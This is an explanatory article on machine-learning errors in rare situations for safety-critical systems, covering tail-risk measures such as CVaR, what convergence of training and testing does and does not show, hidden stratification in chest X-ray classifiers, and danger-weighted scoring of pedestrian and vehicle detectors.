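# Errors in rare situations in safety-critical machine learning: reducing them and measuring convergence

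## Average error, rare situations and four meanings of convergence

Machine learning produces software by fitting a program to examples instead of having a programmer write the rules. Engineers now use learned models in safety-critical systems, such as cars, aircraft, medical devices and factory robots, whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Such a model can get almost everything right and still fail in a rare situation, a kind of input or event that makes up a very small share of its operation (engineers often say "edge case" or "corner case"). These failures barely change the model's average score. Researchers try to reduce them by changing the data, the training or the system around the model. They also try to tell when they have done enough, and tend to point to something that has converged, such as a curve that has gone flat, a failure rate that has settled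 or a list of failures that has stopped growing.

### What training minimises

Training starts from a loss function, a formula that gives each prediction a number, with higher numbers for worse predictions. The simplest loss for a classifier is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A common alternative is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in small steps that lower the average loss over the training examples. Developers then compute the same kind of average on held-out data, which they kept out of training, to estimate how well the model does on new cases.

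If a model encounters situations with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and its mean loss in each is L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, its average loss is p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …. A situation with probability p in which the model always fails therefore adds only p to the error rate. If one camera frame in 10,000 shows an overturned lorry and the model misses every one of them, its accuracy falls by a hundredth of a percentage point. The lorry has the same small weight in training, because each step follows the average of the corrections for the individual examples. Logarithmic loss reduces this problem slightly. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 incurs a loss of 6.9 instead of 1, but the situation still adds only 6.9p to the average loss, which is very small when p is very small.

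This matters only when the model can't handle both common and rare situations, because they compete for its capacity or for the developers' data budget. The National Academies' consensus report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that statistical learning reaches a low overall error by accepting worse performance on rare cases in return for better performance on common ones. *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (2020) calls minimising the average an implicit value judgement about how much a typical mistake should count relative to an unusual but egregious one, which seems right.

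The trade also depends on rare cases staying rare. A hospital that buys an imaging model trained at a university clinic may have a quite different mix of patients, and situations that had little weight in training can then make up much of its work. Even without such a shift, a good average can hide poor performance on a subgroup (a part of the data that shares some property), as has happened with chest X-ray classifiers.

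### Two senses of "tail"

The word "tail" causes confusion in this literature because it can refer to the inputs or to the losses. The tail of the input distribution consists of situations that seldom occur, while the tail of the loss distribution consists of the cases the model handles worst, however often they occur. For example, a strangely shaped vehicle in plain view may be rare but easy for the model, whereas a pedestrian mostly hidden behind a parked van is common in a city but hard. "Tail error" can mean the error in either tail, so it is worth checking which one a paper measures.

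In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) at the driverless-car company Waymo measured average performance and performance on rare objects separately. Their detector finds vehicles in point clouds from lidar, a laser ranging sensor. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector misses fewer objects and reports fewer that aren't there. With every training label available, the detector scored 0.895 on all vehicles, very close to its 0.900 on vehicles between 3 and 7 metres in size, which made up 96% of the total. On vehicles larger than 7 metres it scored 0.602.

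They then asked which unlabelled vehicles were most worth labelling by hand. One method was to train five copies of the detector from different random starting points and pick the vehicles on which the copies disagreed. Of these vehicles, 13.7% were large, compared with 2.6% in a random pick. But the copies also disagree on objects that no detector could make out because they are far away or almost completely hidden. When the team kept only objects that had more than 200 lidar points and were less than 50 metres away, the share of large vehicles rose to 24.6%.

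Jiang and colleagues identify "rare" with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data can reduce, and "hard" with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the scene itself. The obvious strategy of selecting examples that the model got wrong mostly turned up hard ones, and labelling those did not help. Size is only a stand-in for rareness, though, and long vehicles may also be difficult to detect for other reasons.

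Rare situations are a bigger problem because there are often very many kinds of them. A distribution of events is heavy-tailed when very many kinds of event are each rare but together carry a large share of the probability. (Statisticians also speak of heavy-tailed losses, meaning that extremely large values turn up more often than a bell curve would allow.) For example, if 10,000 kinds of odd event on the road each had a probability of one in 100,000 per trip, together they would affect a tenth of all trips. A test set of 100,000 trips would contain each kind once on average, but by chance it would contain no example of about 3,700 of them.

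### Averaging only the worst losses

The conditional value at risk (CVaR), a standard summary of the tail of the loss distribution, is the average loss over the worst given fraction of cases. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that is easy to compute. For a sample of N losses and a chosen fraction τ, such as 1%, the CVaR is the average of the τN largest losses, with τN rounded up. With τ = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as τ shrinks towards 0 it approaches the single worst loss. For a whole distribution instead of a sample, let VaR(u) be the smallest threshold that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 1 − u. The CVaR at level τ is then the average of VaR(u) as u runs from 0 to τ.

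A hypothetical model has a loss of 0.01 on 990 of 1,000 cases and a loss of 1 on the other 10. The table gives the mean loss and the CVaR of the worst 1% for this model and three altered versions.

| Version | Mean loss | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0199 | 1.0 |
| Loss on the 990 halved to 0.005 | 0.01495 | 1.0 |
| Loss on the 10 halved to 0.5 | 0.0149 | 0.5 |
| Loss on the 990 cut to 0.001, loss on the 10 up to 1.5 | 0.01599 | 1.5 |

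Halving the loss on common cases cuts the mean by about 25% but leaves the loss on the worst ten cases unchanged. Halving the loss on those ten also cuts the mean by about 25%, so a developer who watches only the mean cannot tell which improvement occurred. In the last row, the loss on the worst ten cases rises by half, yet the mean still falls by a fifth.

One problem with CVaR is that its value depends on the choice of τ. At 5%, the average includes forty ordinary cases as well as the ten bad ones, and the original model's CVaR drops from 1 to 0.208. A situation much rarer than τ can be almost as hard to detect in this average as in the mean, and one missing from the test data affects neither.

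Training on CVaR directly is also difficult. Neural networks learn from small random batches of examples, and *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) reports that this usual approach fails for CVaR, probably because the estimates from each batch are too noisy. With τ at 1%, only one example in a batch of 100 contributes to the estimate. Training on the worst losses can also make a model report probabilities that don't match the true frequencies. In an example from Löhr and colleagues, the true odds of two outcomes are 80 to 20, but a predictor that minimises only the part of its logarithmic loss above a threshold of one half should report about 61 to 39. It shifts probability towards the outcome on which being wrong would produce the largest loss, which may be what a cautious designer wants.

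### Severity

The mean and CVaR account for harm only if the loss function does. Missing a traffic cone and missing a child can both count as one missed object. Safety engineers instead use risk, which the National Academies report treats as harm multiplied by probability.

The two ways of counting can disagree badly. Let one situation arise in 1% of cases, with an error rate of 5% and a harm of 1 unit per error. Let another arise in one case in 100,000, with an error rate of 50% and a harm of 10,000 units. The rarer situation contributes a hundredth as much to the average error as the common one, and a hundred times as much to the risk. (The arithmetic treats every error as leading to harm. In practice many do not, which is a further reason why an error count is a poor guide.)

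The report proposes that developers divide operation into scenarios, state how severe the possible harm is in each, and collect enough data to reach a different accuracy target for each. Cost-sensitive learning then applies these priorities in training by multiplying the loss on some errors by a larger weight. This deals with the arithmetic above, but it relies on somebody having thought of the scenario and on an estimate of harm that people are prepared to defend.

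### Four things that can converge

When developers say that a metric has converged, they may mean any of four things, and each is evidence for a different claim.

*Convergence of training* means that the training loss has stopped falling. It can show that the algorithm has got about as far as it will with this model, data and settings, but not that the model works on anything new. The National Academies report points out that even a training loss of zero guarantees nothing about the images that the system processes after deployment. Theorists have bounds on the loss, but these rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice. Training loss can also level off when the model has never learned the rare cases, so the original model in the table could stay at 0.0199 indefinitely.

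*Convergence of held-out error* concerns the learning curve, which plots error on held-out data against the amount of training data or computation. The curve has converged when it has flattened or follows a predictable course. This kind of convergence is more useful because designers can use the curve to estimate how much data they need to reach a target accuracy, and a curve that is still improving suggests that more data will help. However, the curve shows average error over data like the held-out set. A million training images contain about ten examples of a situation that occurs once in 100,000, so the learning curve for that situation is still near its start when the overall curve appears to have converged.

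*Convergence of an estimate* means that the uncertainty around a measured failure rate has become small. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as per mile or per query. The estimate can converge even if the model is still bad, as when a million trials show a failure rate of one in ten. A converged estimate can prove that the rate lies in a narrow range, but only for the version and conditions tested. This kind of convergence comes closest of the four to a statement about reliability, and it is usually the most expensive to obtain.

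*Convergence of failure discovery* means that further use or testing reveals few new kinds of failure. Unlike the other three meanings, it concerns what nobody has seen yet. The rate at which new kinds appear is a fair estimate of the share of operation that unseen kinds still make up. With the 10,000 kinds of odd road event described above, roughly one further trip in 27 would bring a new kind after 100,000 trips, and roughly one in 1,500 after 500,000 trips. This example is optimistic because it assumes that all kinds are equally likely and that their number is finite. If some kinds are a thousand times rarer than others, discovery can become very slow while a great many kinds remain unseen, and the slowdown doesn't indicate how dangerous those kinds are.

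The last two kinds of convergence also both depend on test conditions. Engineers can estimate how well a system detects unfamiliar objects by holding back some known objects and checking whether the system flags them. The estimate holds only if the known objects resemble those the system will meet later, and the National Academies committee says nobody can check this before deployment. Dietterich (2025), a computer scientist at Oregon State University who served on the committee, notes in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that learning theory offers guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the deployed system mostly meets inputs that are rare in the training data, its error can be arbitrarily large.

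### How many trials a failure rate takes

Two short formulas give the price of a converged estimate. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The number of failures then follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n gives the estimated failure rate, whose standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p itself gives the relative error, and since 1 − p is practically 1 for a rare failure,

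relative error ≈ 1/√(np).

Since np is the expected number of failures, the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the testers have counted. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means about 100 million trials if the failure rate is one in a million. A 95% interval would still extend about 20% either side of the estimate.

Good systems often show no failures at all in a test, and then the formula has nothing to work with. The rule of three, familiar from drug safety, covers this case. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives np = 2.996, or near enough 3. If n trials have passed without a failure, then with 95% confidence

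failure rate < 3/n.

*Missing data as data* credits the rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises using it for samples larger than 30. Under this rule, three million trials without a failure give an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. One failure in those trials would raise the bound by more than half, to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials.

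Two cautions about the rule in the medical literature also apply to machine learning. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a clinical trial with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them and how long they followed the patients. Similarly, a trial of a machine-learning system counts as a success only if a failure would have been noticed. The rule also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients of a given age or sex, but the bound is looser because a subgroup has fewer trials. Thirty thousand failure-free trials put the overall failure rate below one in 10,000. If only 1% of those trials took place at night, there were 300, and the bound for night-time operation is one in 100.

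Both formulas assume that the trials are independent, that the conditions match those of real use and that the system stays the same. A software update can break the last assumption. Arguments about the safety of driverless cars therefore depend heavily on how many miles the cars have driven and whether those miles meet these assumptions.

### The distance to safety-critical targets

The best-known comparison in the National Academies report shows how far ordinary machine learning is from what safety engineers ask for. An accuracy of 97.0% on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, means 3 errors in 100. That is 30 million times the error rate of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) that is a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone.

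The conclusion still holds on a closer look at the numbers, but the comparison is looser than it seems. The 97.0% is the top-5 accuracy reported in *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), which counts an answer as right if the true label is among the model's five best guesses. The model's single best guess was right 84.3% of the time. The 97.0% figure was also several years old when the report called it today's best.

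The difference in units is a more serious difficulty. ImageNet error is measured per photograph, whereas safety engineers commonly state their targets per hour of operation. Dietterich's slides give one death in 10⁸ hours as an acceptable risk. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a classifier that is wrong on 3% of them makes over a thousand mistakes, most of them harmless because the next picture corrects them. The factor of 30 million therefore does not measure how much classifiers still have to improve. Converting between the two scales is itself a research problem, which *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) addresses for aviation.

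Testing also cannot easily show that a failure rate is below one in 10⁸ hours. By the rule of three, that would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous operation by a single vehicle.

The committee's answer is to add safeguards so that the model does not have to reach the target alone. Engineers can add sensors that work where the camera does not, or have the model output its uncertainty so that the vehicle slows down when uncertainty is high. If six safeguards each miss 3% of hazards and fail independently, together they miss fewer than one in a billion. Independence is difficult to achieve, however, because rare situations often defeat several safeguards at once. Thick fog, for example, degrades both a camera and a lidar.

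## Chest X-ray classifiers that fail on unlabelled subgroups

Medical image archives usually label each image with little more than the diseases it shows. One label can then cover patients whose X-rays look very different and who need very different care. A model may do much worse on some of these unlabelled subgroups than its overall score suggests. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues studied this problem, which they call hidden stratification, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). Their most striking example concerns collapsed lungs.

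### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse partly or completely. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, but a patient who already has a drain is at almost no further risk from it. A classifier that detects pneumothorax is therefore most useful for patients without a drain.

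The drain is also much easier to see on an X-ray than the disease. Radiologists often miss a small untreated pneumothorax. If most of the pneumothorax images in an archive show a drain, a model can score well by learning to recognise drains. Researchers call a cue like this a shortcut, because it is correlated with the label in the data but is not what the label describes.

The team examined a neural network trained on CXR-14, a public archive of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a chest drain.

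The network gives each image a score, and its users choose a threshold above which an image counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises the sensitivity, which is the share of true cases found, but produces more false alarms. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of negative images wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

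The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. At a threshold that wrongly flagged half of the negative images, it missed 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without.

According to the study, 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. If both subgroups are compared with the same negative images, the overall AUC is simply their weighted average:

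AUC = w × AUC(drain) + (1 − w) × AUC(no drain),

where w is the share of cases with a drain. With w = 0.8 this gives 0.91 instead of the reported 0.87, so the published figures don't quite fit together. The formula still shows why the failure stayed hidden. When only a fifth of cases lack a drain, a drop of 0.17 in their AUC lowers the overall figure by just 0.034. A larger test set from the same archive would only have measured that overall figure more precisely, since the shortcut works on held-out images too.

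### Why some subgroups do badly

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name four causes of such failures: few examples, unreliable labels, subtle visual features and misleading cues such as the chest drain. They tested the first two on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 60,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object, grouped into 20 broad classes. They trained a network to predict only the broad classes. When they removed three quarters of the mountain pictures from training, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 71%, but accuracy on the broad class containing them fell only from 87% to 82%. When they instead mislabelled a quarter of the mountain pictures, accuracy on mountains fell to 73%.

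A hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of those that a radiologist had classed as subtle.

A classifier can do worse on a common subgroup than on a rare one. In a set of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the classifier had an AUC of 0.98 on metal implants, which made up 11% of cases, and 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Metal is easy to see, whereas joint degeneration is subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal.

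The authors acknowledge that untreated cases may be harder to see, in addition to lacking a chest drain, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 cannot be attributed entirely to the shortcut.

### Three ways of looking for weak subgroups

The most direct approach is to list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test data, which the authors call schema completion. It worked for hip fractures because a radiologist knew which kinds to look for, but it misses any subgroup that isn't on the list. The labels in CXR-14 covered 14 conditions but no treatments, so checking every label would not have revealed the problem with drains. Labelling every possible subgroup is also impractical, and a new treatment can make the list out of date.

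The team found the drain problem through error auditing, in which an expert looks for patterns in a model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no drain. Auditing doesn't require a list of subgroups, but it depends on what the auditor notices, and a rare subgroup may contribute only two or three errors even if the model fails on every case in it.

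The team also tried clustering, which groups images automatically by similarity. They used the numbers that the network computes just before its final output to split each class into two to five clusters, then compared high-error and low-error clusters that had more than 100 images. For pneumothorax, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error one, which would have given an auditor a strong hint that the errors were linked to drains. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where cases of degenerative disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other. The minimum cluster size also rules out the smallest subgroups.

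### Automating the search

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a method that finds weak subgroups and suggests a description of each. It has three steps.

1. **Embed.** A network trained on pairs of images and text turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers. Images with similar content get similar embeddings, and phrases that describe them get embeddings nearby.
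2. **Slice.** A clustering algorithm groups images that have similar embeddings and on which the model makes similar mistakes.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in each cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. It then searches a list of candidate phrases for the one that best matches the remainder.

The slicing step uses a mixture model, which treats each image as coming from one of several unseen clusters. For an image with embedding z, true label y and predicted label ŷ, the algorithm adds up the following product over all clusters j:

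P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ.

It adjusts the clusters to maximize the total of the logarithms of these sums. The setting γ controls how much similarity of errors counts relative to visual similarity. A small γ produces clusters of images that look alike but may not share a type of error, while a large γ produces clusters of images that share a type of error but may have nothing else in common.

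To test Domino, the team created 1,235 problems with known weak subgroups, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made one kind of example rare in some problems and added a misleading correlation or wrong labels in others. Domino found 36% of these subgroups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. For photographs, its top-ranked description was the subgroup's correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of problems, depending on the type of subgroup.

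On photographs with misleading correlations, Domino did worse than sorting the images into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The chest-drain problem also involves a misleading correlation, so looking through the missed cases may be a better starting point than using a sophisticated clustering method.

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give developers a false sense of security. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular weak subgroup, and a method that finds 36% of such subgroups doesn't find it. Even if the method never raises false alarms, the chance only falls to 39%. Failing to find new failures is therefore weak evidence that none remain.

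Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, adapted Domino to form clusters without the true diagnoses and applied it to a classifier that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The classifier's accuracy was about 90% on most clusters but below 60% on some. Grouping patients by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group with comparably low accuracy. But the low-accuracy clusters did not match any of those attributes well, so it is hard to tell a doctor which patients they contain.

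### Do newer models still have these gaps?

Most recent tests suggest that they do. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Within the smallest quarter of pneumothorax cases, they compared those with and without a chest tube, which largely deals with the objection that untreated cases are simply smaller. They also had the models outline the pneumothorax and measured the overlap with the correct outline by the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1. The table gives results for four models when the team trained only a simple final layer and left the rest of the network unchanged.

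| Model | Detection, tube | Detection, no tube | Outline, tube | Outline, no tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | 0.939 | 0.483 | 0.226 | 0.276 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.967 | 0.500 | 0.212 | 0.219 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.935 | 0.517 | 0.201 | 0.241 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.867 | 0.440 | 0.139 | 0.154 |

The models outlined pneumothoraces without a tube slightly better than those with one, so the cases without a tube do not seem harder to see. But the models were far worse at detecting them, which is good evidence that they were using the tube as a shortcut. Ark+ had an AUC of 0.964 over all pneumothorax cases. The paper calls the detection scores sensitivities in one place and AUCs in another. They are probably sensitivities, which would mean the models missed about half of the small pneumothoraces without a tube. Adapting the whole network raised MedImageInsight's score for these cases to 0.720 but did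 not significantly help most of the other models.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that learn by matching images to text. Five detected pneumothorax better in images with a chest drain than in images without one. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another archive, so it had little performance to lose when drains were absent. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found that MedCLIP, one of the six, was also more confident that a pneumothorax was present when the image showed a drain, even among images without the pneumothorax label.

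Such gaps are not confined to drains. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, compared average accuracy with accuracy on the worst subgroup in three kinds of medical image. Even with a training method intended to protect weak subgroups, the figures were 84.6% and 69.6% for chest X-rays and 71.9% and 39.1% for skin lesions. (The average gives each diagnosis equal weight, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

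*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) provides a counterexample. The team tested a commercial chest X-ray model on subgroups that included patients with and without drains. The model's AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and no subgroup did worse than the full test set by more than the margin the team had allowed. Developers can therefore avoid hidden stratification in subgroups they know about, but the study does not show how the model performs on subgroups the team did not test.

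Oakden-Rayner and colleagues argued that regulators should not certify models without careful tests for hidden stratification. In a post on The Health Care Blog, a co-author suggested that such tests could improve regulation without greatly increasing the burden on developers. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) describes performance on subgroups as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Because this guide covers pathology, it is only indirect evidence of what the agency now requires of chest X-ray models.

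Reporting results by subgroup also requires labels for the subgroups. CXR-14 has no drain labels, so *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) trained a separate model to predict them. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) did the same for CheXpert, another large archive, and discarded uncertain predictions. Wrong drain labels can make a gap look smaller than it is. If 10% of the cases in each group belong in the other, and these errors are unrelated to the classifier's scores, a true AUC gap of 0.17 appears as about 0.14.

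### Small subgroups and false alarms

Even with perfect labels, small subgroups give imprecise results. The hip-fracture test contained only 38 subtle fractures. Finding 34 of them gives a 95% interval for sensitivity of roughly 76% to 96%, which is wide but excludes the overall sensitivity of 98.1%. Li and colleagues had only 138 small pneumothorax cases without a tube, which they divided among five test rounds. The interval for Ark+ ran from 0.357 to 0.600.

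Results can also mislead when a subgroup is large but contains few patients with the disease. The weakest skin-lesion subgroup that Bissoto and colleagues found had 721 benign lesions, 17 malignant ones and an accuracy of 5%. Nearly all of the errors must have been false alarms, so the accuracy is almost no guide to how often the classifier missed cancers. Even if it had found all 17, its true miss rate could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence.

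Testing many subgroups, however, makes false alarms likely. When there is no real difference, a test at the usual 5% significance level raises a false alarm one time in 20. With 20 independent subgroups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 it is over 99%. Chance can also exaggerate the size of a gap. If a model has a true error rate of 10% in each of 100 subgroups and the testers have 50 cases from each, the worst subgroup will typically show an error rate of about 22% by chance.

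To test whether the differences in accuracy between CIFAR-100 subgroups could be due to chance, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shuffled the subgroup labels within each broad class. The variance in accuracy between subgroups fell by 66% on average, so most of the original variance reflected real differences, but random groupings would produce about a third of it.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 100 subgroups, a 5% level becomes 0.05%. This controls false alarms, but each subgroup needs about 2.4 times as many cases to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given gap. Developers can also search for weak subgroups in one set of data and measure them in another, as both Domino studies did. The search does not bias the second measurement, but developers have to split their few rare cases between the two sets.

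Combining attributes makes the shortage worse. Li and colleagues checked eye photographs for seven attributes, including age, camera and focus. Even if each had only two values, there would be 128 combinations, many with hardly any patients. The team therefore examined one attribute at a time and left out groups below a minimum size. This makes the estimates more stable but excludes the rarest patients from the worst-group score.

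## Pedestrian and vehicle detectors: weighing errors by the danger they cause

An object detector takes camera images or lidar points and draws a box around each car, cyclist or pedestrian. The danger of a detection error on the road changes from moment to moment, unlike in the X-ray studies, where a patient either had a chest drain or did not. Missing a parked car 50 metres ahead may not matter yet, but a vehicle travelling at 36 km/h will be only 10 metres from it four seconds later. Standard detection scores don't account for this change in danger, but several recent metrics are designed to.

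### How testers score a detector

Testers compare the detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. A common rule accepts a match when the boxes' intersection over union, the area or volume they share divided by the total they cover, is above a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7. This rule works poorly for pedestrians, whose boxes are so small that a slight shift can leave no overlap. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a widely used dataset of driving scenes, therefore matches boxes by the distance between their centres.

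A predicted box with a match is a true positive (TP). A predicted box without one is a false positive (FP), or phantom, and a real object without one is a false negative (FN), or miss. From these counts,

precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

The detector also gives each box a confidence score. Raising the threshold on this score reduces phantoms but increases misses, as in the X-ray studies. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. The nuScenes benchmark averages it over matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and over ten object classes.

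None of these measures accounts for danger. If a detector finds 19 of 20 objects, its recall is 95% whether the twentieth is a parked car 45 metres away or a pedestrian in the vehicle's path. Averaging over classes changes the weight of each object, but only according to how common its class is (the average nuScenes frame has 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians). A pedestrian on the far pavement still counts as much as one stepping off the kerb. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) argues that recall matters more than precision for pedestrians and cyclists, because missing one is worse than reporting one who isn't there. Prioritising recall in this way still treats all misses alike, regardless of how much danger each person was in.

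The benchmark weights errors by danger in one crude way, by ignoring distant objects. It scores vehicles only up to 50 metres away and pedestrians only up to 40 (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026).

### Turning an error into braking or steering

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ask how hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer because of each error. For an object at constant speed, the required braking is

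a = v² / (2(R − vt)),

where v is the speed at which the vehicle is closing on the object, R is the distance to it and t is the reaction time, which the authors set at 0.3 seconds. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary car needs to brake at 1.1 m/s² from 50 metres, 2.9 m/s² from 20 metres and 7.1 m/s² from 10 metres. At 100 km/h, a stationary car 50 metres away already requires 9.3 m/s², close to the physical limit, so the benchmark's range limit is too short for fast roads.

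A missed object's score is the highest braking demand while the detector was missing it. The full calculation also allows for the object's own acceleration. In the paper, a demand below 2 m/s² counts as safe and one of 4 m/s² or more counts as critical.

A phantom makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily, so its score, called the "false speed reduction", is the average braking demand multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. One phantom about 20 metres ahead never required more than 1.6 m/s² of braking, but it lasted 19 seconds and scored 7.2 m/s. The score is better read as an index than as a real loss of speed, because the formula keeps adding braking after the vehicle would have stopped. The worst phantom scored 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, for this reason.

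The steering score is the smallest sideways acceleration that would avoid the collision. Two cars 1.8 metres wide need 2.3 metres between their centres if the safety margin is half a metre. Moving that far in 2 seconds takes 1.15 m/s² of sideways acceleration, and moving that far in 1 second takes 4.6 m/s².

Kaul and colleagues applied these scores to three detection systems on nuScenes. They followed each missed object or phantom over time as one track. The table gives their results for cars.

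| System | Missed cars | Critical misses | Phantom cars | Critical phantoms | Total false speed reduction (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 | 4,723 |

AB3DMOT produced fewer false positives than CenterPoint, but its false positives caused more braking because they lasted longer. Ranking the two systems by their number of false positives would have reversed the order.

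For cars and trucks, the authors rate 70% to 84% of missed objects as safe when judged by braking, 76% to 93% of phantoms as safe when judged by speed reduction, and 98% to 99% of all errors as safe when judged by steering. The 84% is hard to reconcile with their counts, in which at least 21% of misses are critical for every system and class. Even so, most errors on this dataset would clearly have called for little or no evasive action.

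### How severe are the severe errors?

The study compares its scores with established measures of urgency, not with average precision. The best known is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. The phantom score largely reproduces it, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (negative because less time means more danger). The braking score for misses has a correlation of at most 0.41 in absolute value with any established measure.

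Part of that difference is useful. A vehicle travelling at 25 m/s towards a stopped car 100 metres away has 4 seconds to collision but needs to brake at 3.4 m/s². Of the missed tracks that required more than 3 m/s², 32% had more than 4 seconds to collision, and a threshold on time alone would have excluded them.

Another part probably comes from how the authors select errors to score. They work out everywhere each vehicle could be within the next 5 seconds if it accelerated, braked or swerved moderately, and score a pair if these areas overlap. After 5 seconds each area extends about 26 metres to either side, so two vehicles 50 metres apart sideways can qualify. The braking formula then uses only the distance ahead, as if both were in the same lane. About 90% of the critical missed cars were outside the vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 metres.

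Kaul and colleagues therefore call the severe counts upper bounds. When they predicted a single path for each vehicle and kept only pairs whose boxes would collide, the number of critical misses across all three systems fell from 2,946 to 47. The correlation between the braking score and a simpler measure of required braking rose from 0.30 to 0.68. The lower count isn't exact either, because a single predicted path leaves out collisions that a later swerve would cause. Since the two counts differ by a factor of more than 60, the method is useful for finding errors that an engineer should look at, as Kaul and colleagues recommend, but not for measuring how many are dangerous.

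### Choosing test frames by risk

The effort study covers only cars and trucks. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) applies danger weighting to pedestrians, and does so earlier, when testers decide which images to examine. RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, and a slice is a subgroup of images, such as night scenes.

1. **List the risks.** A language model proposes conditions that might hide a pedestrian, and an engineer keeps those that simple signals can detect.
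2. **Tag the frames.** Brightness, sharpness and the boxes of a pedestrian detector show which conditions each frame seems to meet.
3. **Score and select.** Each condition has a weight that reflects its severity, how often it occurs, how hard it is to detect and how likely people are to trust the system too much. A frame's score is the sum of its weights, and testers examine the frames with the highest scores.
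4. **Report coverage.** The results state which conditions had too few frames to support a conclusion.

Hüger tried this on 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset and selected 200 of them. The weights, which are engineering judgements, ranged from 0.05 for motion blur to 0.23 for pedestrians near vehicles that might hide them.

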